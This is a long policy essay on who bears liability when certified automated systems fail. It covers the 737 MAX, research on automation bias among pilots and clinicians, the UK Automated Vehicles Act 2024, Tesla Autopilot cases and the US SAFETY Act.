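The FAA has the strongest protection from liability. In United States v. Varig Airlines (1984), the airline and victims' families sued the government over a 1973 fire that started in a Boeing 707's lavatory and killed most of the people on board. They said the FAA's predecessor had certified the aircraft even though its lavatory waste bins broke the fire-safety rules. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence but exempts decisions that involve policy discretion, and the court held that this exemption covered the choice to spot-check manufacturers'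 work instead of inspecting everything. The manufacturer and the airline were responsible for complying with the rules.

This protection is sensible, because if the government had to pay for every defect its inspectors missed, it might certify very little or spend enormous sums on checking. But it also lets the FAA invite airlines and passengers to rely on its finding without paying when the finding is careless. The court held in 1988 that the government can be liable if an agency ignores a specific, mandatory requirement. Accepting a manufacturer's optimistic view of pilots, however, would probably count as a matter of judgement and so be protected.

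### Why pilots can usually trust the certificate

Pilots' trust in certified aircraft is usually well founded, because certification is one part of a larger system. The approved design stays fixed unless the regulator accepts a change. Pilots train on the type they fly, airlines must report serious incidents, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's documentation and outside validation as a model for AI.

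Each of these safeguards failed to some extent with the MAX. Boeing changed MCAS substantially during development, revising the software for low-speed flight in March 2016. It checked the new version in a simulator and kept the same hazard classification. Some of the finished aircraft did not match the certified design. Every MAX was supposed to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service. Boeing then decided it wasn't a safety problem and left the fix for a later software update. KNKT concluded that the missing message made it harder for engineers to find the faulty sensor and for the crew to understand what was happening.

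Pilot training left out MCAS, the flight-control system that pilots were expected to counteract if it malfunctioned. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed did not fully report the problems during their flight. A full report might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash. In a December 2018 analysis, made public a year later, the FAA had estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying under the emergency directive while Boeing worked on a correction, so for those months it again relied on pilots to react properly. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

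The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can overcome with the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

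## How people supervise machines they expect to work

Boeing's three-second assumption was a prediction about how people behave when a machine they trust goes wrong. Psychologists began testing such predictions in the early 1990s. They found that people supervising a system that usually works get worse at noticing when it fails, and that training and experience only partly help. Holding people accountable improved their performance in some experiments but not in others, which complicates the main argument for keeping users liable, that liability makes them careful.

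### Missed failures and wrong instructions

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into omission errors, such as missing a tumour that a program did not flag, and commission errors, such as following a program's instruction when better evidence contradicts it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others its performance switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse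 than the others at catching its misses. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

Certifiers generally want a system to perform consistently, but consistency seems to have led these people to stop checking. The problem appeared only when they had other work to do, though, and an employer can change how much other work they have.

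In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

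The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Afterwards, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, but it was actually right 94 per cent of the time. They followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy, which suggests that telling radiologists a program's error rate may do little to make them check its results. But students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 in 100 events overall, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing it would have made their overall performance worse.

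*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and explains both complacency and bias mainly by attention. Someone with several tasks must sometimes neglect one, and it makes sense to neglect the one a reliable machine is handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person trusts the machine more and checks it less. People may even look at evidence that contradicts the machine without taking it in.

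Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, crews of two made as many errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which are the kind the radiologist made. Letting trainees experience the machine's failures helped more, but did not eliminate the problem.

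### Accountable for what?

If the threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful, it is presumably because they expect to have to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this idea with students in a similar flight simulation. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to answer for their response speed or steering did not reduce these errors.

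This supports keeping users liable, since malpractice courts judge roughly whether the doctor decided carefully. But the radiologist also answers to the hospital. If her manager counts scans per hour, she is accountable for speed every day and for accuracy only if a patient sues. Even then, her insurer will probably pay. The students expected to explain themselves soon after the experiment, so they had a much more immediate reason to be careful than a doctor who might face a lawsuit years later.

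Accountability may also do less for professionals, who already take their work seriously. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, because conscientious pilots might both feel more responsible and check more. If the feeling matters, an employer or a profession may be better able to create it than a court.

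The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that would have confirmed their decisions but were not there. A court should therefore be wary of a radiologist's testimony that she checked a scan, even if she is sincere. A record of how long she had the scan open would be better evidence.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. Accountability may thus help most when a machine makes many mistakes for people to catch, and most certified systems should make fewer.

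Accountability can also encourage people to do whatever their audience will approve of. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise this possibility in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* for managers who use an algorithm's advice in reports to others. The mock jurors were harsh towards radiologists who dismissed a correct finding from the AI, which gives doctors a similar reason to agree with AI.

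### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, an earlier one that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, so that the product would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

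These drops probably overstate what happens in a clinic, because few hospitals would keep a program that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases. Other studies found harm from wrong advice too. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a multicentre trial in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone.

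Language models may be harder to supervise because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors saw unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The others saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

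If the errors did damage only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 23 points. The advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

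*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines when doctors resist a wrong answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers, with links to its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

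In 48 cases the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and a physician who was already half persuaded may have been more inclined to see support in the sources. Still, the result casts doubt on a safeguard. When the FDA exempts some software from review, it relies on a doctor being able to examine the basis for a recommendation, and some of these physicians examined it and were misled. They seem less blameworthy than a radiologist who glances at a scan for eleven seconds, because they did check.

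Pathologists seem to resist wrong advice better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimates. The program generally improved their performance, but in about 7 per cent of assessments the experts abandoned a correct judgement because of its wrong advice. These reversals were no more frequent under a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the program less.

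*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower rate from a randomised trial, in which pathologists were misled into adopting the AI's wrong answer in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so pathologists were misled in a tenth of the cases where they could have been. That one-in-ten rate is the better measure of how well pathologists work as a safeguard, although the 0.2 per cent figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the program.

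Newer AI systems are more accurate than the models in some of these studies, so doctors will get wrong advice less often. If the laboratory research applies to doctors, they will also become less likely to catch it.

### Does the certificate itself change reliance?

A certificate might build trust before anyone has used the system, much as ten correct suggestions at the start did for the Dratsch radiologists. Research on this is limited. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in which a certification label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from earlier work on trust labels, including one study that found no evidence of increased trust. It also reports interviews with 16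 people, most of whom work with AI, about labels showing a model's accuracy and energy use. The interviewees' trust depended heavily on the credibility of the label's issuer, but they disagreed about whether developers should be able to certify themselves.

These studies asked people about their attitudes. They did not test whether people with a certified system were more likely to accept a wrong answer, and attitudes do not reliably predict that. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Each person saw either no label, a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

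The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and rate it as less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people who saw a warning were about as convinced that they had been right as those who saw no label, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment was not quite large enough to rule out a small benefit. The fullest warning might have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

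A certificate is the opposite of a warning label, so it might likewise raise users' opinion of a system without much effect on how closely they check it. However, the warning-label finding concerns flattery about personal quarrels and may not apply to chest scans. Skitka's students followed an aid they underrated, which also suggests that everyday experience with a system matters more than beliefs about its reliability. If so, a certificate may reduce care mostly by changing what employers allow. A hospital might allow eleven seconds per scan with a certified program when it would never have done so with an untested one.

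An experiment could help show whether certification affects how well people supervise a machine. Researchers would give two groups of radiologists the same program, tell only one group that a regulator had approved it, and count how many of the program's errors each group caught.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can protect automated systems much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When something goes wrong, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what the system did, and the technology keeps its reputation. The idea overlaps with the "liability sink", but it covers who seems to be at fault as well as who pays.

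One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. A light on their control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Boeing's early statements about the 737 MAX pilots would fit the pattern too.

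In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers inadequately and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

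Vasquez could have watched the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber chose to have one person watch a car drive itself for hours. The chest-scan radiologist is in a similar position, since she decided how to look at the scan but probably not how many scans she had to read. Elish's idea explains why people tend to overlook the employer's decision, though it does not prove that the operator did nothing wrong.

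Operators can also feel less responsible than they are. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which is mainly about military software, calls this distance from responsibility a "moral buffer" and warns that it grows when users see the system as a legitimate authority. An official certificate could plausibly give the system that authority. The operator might then feel little responsibility while using the system and still take most of the blame after an accident.

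### Excuse the user or charge the deployer?

Some people conclude from this research that the law should excuse users, because their lapses are predictable. Their argument is strongest where almost everyone fails. Only one of Skitka's students resisted every wrong instruction, and it seems unfair to call someone careless for a mistake that nearly any careful person would make. Courts applying the standard of care should therefore consider how reasonable people actually perform after an hour of watching a reliable machine.

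But a lapse can be predictable across a group without being unavoidable for each member. Insurers can predict roughly how many drivers will look at their phones next year, and those drivers are still at fault. The failure rates in these studies also vary, from about a tenth of the AI's errors in the lung pathology trial to more than half in the mammography experiment. Excusing everyone who uses a certified system would excuse the doctor who never checked a source along with the doctor who checked one and was misled. It would also remove a form of accountability that might make some users more careful, although the experiments with pilots suggest the loss could be small.

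The research better supports the other conclusion, that deployers should be liable because they can design the work differently. People in the 1993 experiment caught failures well when they had nothing else to do, and the pathologists made larger errors when they had to hurry. Hospitals control workloads and time limits, and individual doctors often don't. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* adds that productivity targets and time pressure push reviewers towards routinely accepting AI output. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise attributes the problem to organisation and technical design as well as to individual users.

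There is also some evidence that redesigning an assistant can reduce over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found that doctors wrongly accepted 26 per cent of a simulated assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. Over-reliance fell when the assistant responded to high trust either by giving reasons why its answer might be wrong or by imposing a pause. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68 per cent of the assistant's correct diagnoses, so a hospital cannot solve the problem just by making its staff suspicious.

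This evidence is still thin. Srinivasan and Thomason tested only 20 doctors in each condition, using synthetic patients. The assistant relied on the doctors to report their trust in it after every case, and attempts to infer that trust from their behaviour worked poorly. The doctors also learned the right answer each time, whereas eight months passed before anyone found the tumour on the chest scan. In practice the developer, not the hospital, often controls what the program shows. A hospital facing unlimited liability for its doctors' complacency might also stop using a program that prevents more errors than it causes, as the language model used by Chanda's physicians did.

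These are reasons to ask whether the deployer took reasonable precautions rather than make it pay for every miss, but they don't put the burden back on the user. If everyone knows that people stop checking under certain conditions, an employer that creates those conditions can foresee the harm. The evidence that helps the radiologist therefore also counts against the hospital.

However, excusing the user could unintentionally free the hospital from liability too. American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, but if a court finds that the radiologist was not negligent, because a careful colleague would also have missed the tumour, the hospital is not liable on that basis. The patient would then have to show that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by expecting the radiologist to clear a scan in eleven seconds. That requires evidence about staffing, targets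 and reading times, most of which the hospital holds. A legislature that excused users because of this research would therefore need to ensure that patients could sue the deployer for its own negligence and obtain those records.

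## Britain's immunity for people in authorised self-driving cars

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in the driving seat of a car that the government has authorised as self-driving commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. A company named in the authorisation is responsible to a regulator for the driving, and an insurer compensates anyone the car injures. The user's immunity is not yet in force. It blocks only criminal prosecutions, unlike the kind described earlier, which stops injured people from suing.

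### What the government has to find

The transport secretary can authorise a car only if it passes the "self-driving test". The car must have a feature that allows it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road to step in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. A car might pass the test only for motorways in daylight, so the authorisation has to specify where and when the car may drive itself.

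This finding is directly relevant to whether the user was to blame. The agency that certified the chest-scan program assumed that a radiologist would read every scan, but a self-driving authorisation means that nobody needs to watch the road, so it would be odd to prosecute someone for not watching it.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer. This company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and must keep the car up to the test's standard. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it misleads the regulator about safety, which is roughly what prosecutors accused Boeing of.

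### What the user still answers for

The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. That person must be in a position to take control but not actually controlling the car. (Cars that never need such a person will have a licensed operator instead.)

A user-in-charge is immune from offences that arise from how the car is driven, including speeding, careless driving and causing death by dangerous driving. The immunity also covers penalty charges, such as a fine for straying into a bus lane. It can continue after the car hands back control, if the car has created a situation that a careful and competent driver couldn't escape.

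The user still has other duties. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) says the user must make sure that the car is insured and roadworthy, that any load is secure and that children wear seat belts. The user must also hold a licence, be fit to drive and stay awake in the driving seat. Users are responsible for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car parked. A drunk user could therefore be charged with drink-driving, but not with causing a death by the way the car drove.

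Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, users can keep their immunity even when the car's authorisation doesn't cover the drive. If the feature switches on somewhere it isn't authorised to drive, the user keeps the immunity unless they tampered with the car or knew that someone else had. If the government withdraws the authorisation, a user who couldn't reasonably have known about the withdrawal also keeps the immunity. This leaves the company and the regulator, rather than the user, to keep track of what the authorisation covers.

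The immunity works in court much like an affirmative defence, because an accused user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no request from the car to take over had expired. Most of the evidence will be in the car's data. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law-reform bodies whose joint review led to the Act, recommended recording when the self-driving feature turns on or off, when the car asks the user to take over, and when it detects a collision. They wanted the data kept for 39 months, to cover the three years people have to bring injury claims and three more months to retrieve it. The government said it was considering this in the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The proposal is meant for insurance claims, but an accused user would need the same records.

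### The transition demand

The immunity can end while the car is still driving. When a human needs to take over, for example because the car is about to leave the motorway, the car issues a "transition demand" for the user to take control within a set time. Under rules the government must make, any lawful user, including one with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. It must then signal that the time is up, and deal safely with a user who hasn't responded.

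Once the time is up, the user is responsible for the driving, even if they never touched the wheel. But the user is immune again if the offence happened because the car failed to meet its authorisation's requirement to deal safely with the lack of a response. The user only has to produce enough evidence to raise this point, and prosecutors then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The Act doesn't specify how long the user has to take back control. An existing UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds, after which the car must stop itself safely. The UN's newer draft regulation on automated driving sets no minimum and leaves the manufacturer to justify its choice.

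### The insurer pays first

Most compensation falls under an older law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driving seat can also claim for their own injuries, which compulsory motor insurance doesn't normally cover.

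The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was legally liable to the victim, such as another driver or the car's manufacturer. This moves the hardest part of the dispute from an injured person to a company with lawyers and access to some of the data. American patients often lost software cases because they couldn't identify the design flaw, and an insurer may lose for the same reason. It would then bear the cost and presumably pass it on through premiums, so car owners as a group would pay for the software's mistakes even though the user is free of blame.

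The 2018 Act also gives people some financial reasons to be careful. A victim who was partly at fault receives less. The insurer owes nothing to a person in charge if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that wasn't appropriate. A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if that person made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. In those cases, the insurer must still pay other victims, but it can recover the money from the person responsible to the extent the policy allows.

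### One crash under both Acts

Suppose both Acts are fully in force and Anna is on a motorway in a car authorised to drive itself there. She is watching a film on the built-in screen, which the rules would allow, although they wouldn't let her use her phone. The traffic slows, but the car brakes too late and hits a motorcyclist, breaking his leg. Anna injures her neck.

The car had not issued a transition demand, so Anna has committed no driving offence. The regulator can investigate and penalise the company behind the car. The insurer pays both the motorcyclist and Anna. It may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer by proving that the car was defective. If the motorcyclist had swerved into Anna's lane without looking, his compensation would be reduced.

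Now suppose the car detects roadworks ahead and gives Anna ten seconds to take over. The screen switches off and an alarm sounds, but she has turned round to look for a bag on the back seat. The car signals that the time is up and begins to slow down. Four seconds later, it hits the motorcyclist.

Prosecutors could now charge Anna with careless driving, and perhaps something more serious. The law treats her as the driver, but not as having steered or braked herself. A court would compare her failure to act with what a careful and competent driver would have done. Anna could reply that the car should have driven safely even when she didn't respond. If there was evidence that it had slowed dangerously or failed to react to a motorcyclist in plain view, the prosecution would have to disprove her account. If the crash had happened six seconds into the demand, she would still have been immune,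 because the car was supposed to drive safely until the ten seconds were over.

The motorcyclist would be paid in any case. Under the 2018 wording, a car is "driving itself" only if nobody needs to monitor it, and an insurer might have argued that somebody did need to once the ten seconds ran out. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces that wording, so that a car is driving itself whenever it travels with an authorised feature engaged. Even under the old wording, the same insurer would probably have had to pay for Anna's negligence as a driver.

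The new definition matters more to Anna, because she can still claim for her neck injury, reduced by her share of the fault. If the law had counted her as an ordinary driver, she would probably have received nothing without separate injury cover. So missing a transition demand completely changes Anna's position in criminal law, but affects who gets paid much less.

### The reasons for the immunity and the objections to it

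In their 2022 report, the Law Commissions argued that someone who has been told they needn't watch the road can't fairly be expected to notice hazards. Under their proposals, the user would not have to react even to a burst tyre unless the car issued a transition demand. They also wanted regulators to learn from crashes and correct the software, and prosecuting the user would do little to help with that. The Department for Transport adds that many traffic offences are strict, meaning that a driver can be guilty without having been careless. Without the immunity, a user could be convicted for speeding that the software caused.

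The case for this immunity assumes that the authorisation is right. The government proposes that authorised cars should be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was too low. In a previous consultation, 56 per cent had supported it and 39 per cent had opposed it. The government answers that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that a stricter British rule might delay cars that would save lives.

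The paper cites research that gives the critics some support. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If one company can already do that, matching a careful human may not be a very ambitious standard. But a minimum standard has to suit every applicant, and Waymo's results are weak evidence of what the others can achieve.

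The handover is a weaker point in the scheme. In 2023 the House of Commons Transport Committee warned that people would lose driving skills as cars did more of the driving, and would then have to take over in difficult conditions. It asked the government to consider changing the driving test. People who have stopped watching a reliable machine are also slow to understand what has gone wrong, and ten seconds may not be enough for everyone. In May 2024 Parliament made users responsible from the end of the transition period, but in December 2025 the Department for Transport was still asking for evidence on whether drivers can safely resume control and whether they need training. *Automated vehicles* acknowledges that the draft safety principles don't cover the handover, because the government intends to deal with it in other rules.

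Those rules will largely decide whether the immunity is fair. If the time allowed is too short, users will lose their immunity and be blamed as soon as the car can't cope, much as Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS within seconds. The main protection against this is the requirement that the car deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and the government should probably enforce it more strictly than any time limit.

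The immunity may also leave nobody to prosecute after a death. The self-driving company can be fined or lose its authorisation, but it does not take on a driver's criminal liability. It could be prosecuted for lying to the regulator, or for corporate manslaughter in an extreme case. An honest company whose software makes a fatal mistake will usually face only regulatory penalties. Bereaved families may find that hard to accept, but it would not be better to convict a passenger who was allowed to watch a film.

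### Progress by late 2026

Nobody has yet used the immunity, because the government can't authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first one. The roads minister published a draft on June 17, 2026 and said that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). He also said in a letter that the full system should be ready by late 2027, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*).

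The insurer-first rule has been in force since April 2021 but has not yet applied to any car. It covers only cars on an official list of automated vehicles, and the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

One part of the 2024 Act, which allows permits for automated passenger services, including trials without a driver, did take effect on May 15, 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, but not under that permit scheme. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by then. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars are licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. For now,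 that driver is in much the same position as Rafaela Vasquez was in Uber's test car in Arizona.

### Tesla drivers and unapproved automation

The British immunity does not cover driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a person to supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot was such a system in 2019, when it was involved in two fatal crashes in the United States. Carmakers there certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and no agency had found that Autopilot could drive unsupervised.

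On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected Riad's hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. In People v. Riad, thought to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a widely available system of this type, he pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He received two years' probation in 2023, and the court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

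Riad would have had no immunity in Britain either, because his job was to watch the road. But if the same car had been authorised to drive itself on motorways, and had carried on into the town without issuing a transition demand, its user would have been immune, even if they had behaved exactly as Riad did. The difference is that the government would have told that user it was safe not to watch.

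The other crash led to a civil trial. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

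McGee settled with the plaintiffs. At the trial of Benavides v. Tesla, he accepted that he was at fault but said he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee alone. On August 1, 2025, the federal jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, leaving Tesla to appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

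The jury's division of fault seems reasonable, since McGee looked away from a road he was supposed to be watching and Tesla could foresee that drivers would trust Autopilot too much. Britain's new law also addresses Tesla's part by making it a crime for a business to market driver assistance in a way likely to confuse people into thinking the car can drive itself. But the plaintiffs in Florida waited more than six years for a verdict and had to prove Tesla was at fault to get anything from it. A British motorcyclist hit by an authorised car would only have to show that the car caused the crash.

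## The US SAFETY Act and buyers of certified security technology

The US SAFETY Act of 2002 stops victims of a terrorist attack from suing the businesses and schools that bought government-approved security technology. This protects users more than Britain's later immunity for users of authorised cars, which prevents prosecution but still lets injured people claim compensation. The Act has rarely mattered in court because it applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that the attack was an act of terrorism. The best-known attempt by a buyer to use it, by MGM Resorts, ended in an $800 million settlement.

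### Two levels of approval

Fourteen months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act to keep fear of enormous lawsuits from driving useful technology off the market. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the scheme and interprets "technology" broadly enough to include software, guard services and sniffer dogs.

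DHS approves technology at two levels, and the lower is called designation. The statute, printed in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), lists seven criteria for designation. They include the technology's record, the scientific evidence for it, how large the seller's liability could be, and the likelihood that nobody will deploy it without legal protection. DHS can weigh these as it sees fit, and a technology doesn't have to meet them all. A designation is therefore partly a finding that the seller needs protection, which is no evidence that the product works. But according to DHS's *Designations*, a technology must also have proved effective in operational testing or earlier use.

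Designation limits what victims can recover from the seller. They have to sue in federal court, they can't get punitive damages, and the court deducts whatever they are entitled to from other sources, such as their own insurance. The seller's total liability for one attack can't exceed the insurance DHS requires it to carry. DHS can't require more insurance than the seller could buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. A designation normally lasts five years, but equipment deployed in that time stays protected as long as it is in use.

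DHS calls the higher level Certification, although both levels are certificates in the ordinary sense. At this level, DHS reviews the design and decides whether the technology will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller supplies the safety and hazard analyses. If DHS approves the technology, courts must presume that the seller is entitled to the government contractor defence.

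The U.S. Supreme Court set out the government contractor defence in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he couldn't get out through the escape hatch. Under Boyle, a company isn't liable under state law for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the company warned the government of any dangers the company knew about but the government didn't.

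The SAFETY Act extends the government contractor defence to companies that wrote their own specifications and sell to private customers. DHS's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) concludes that the defence bars claims over defective design and failure to warn. A victim can defeat it only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to DHS. A seller that honestly submitted a careless hazard analysis would apparently keep its protection.

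### The rule that frees buyers

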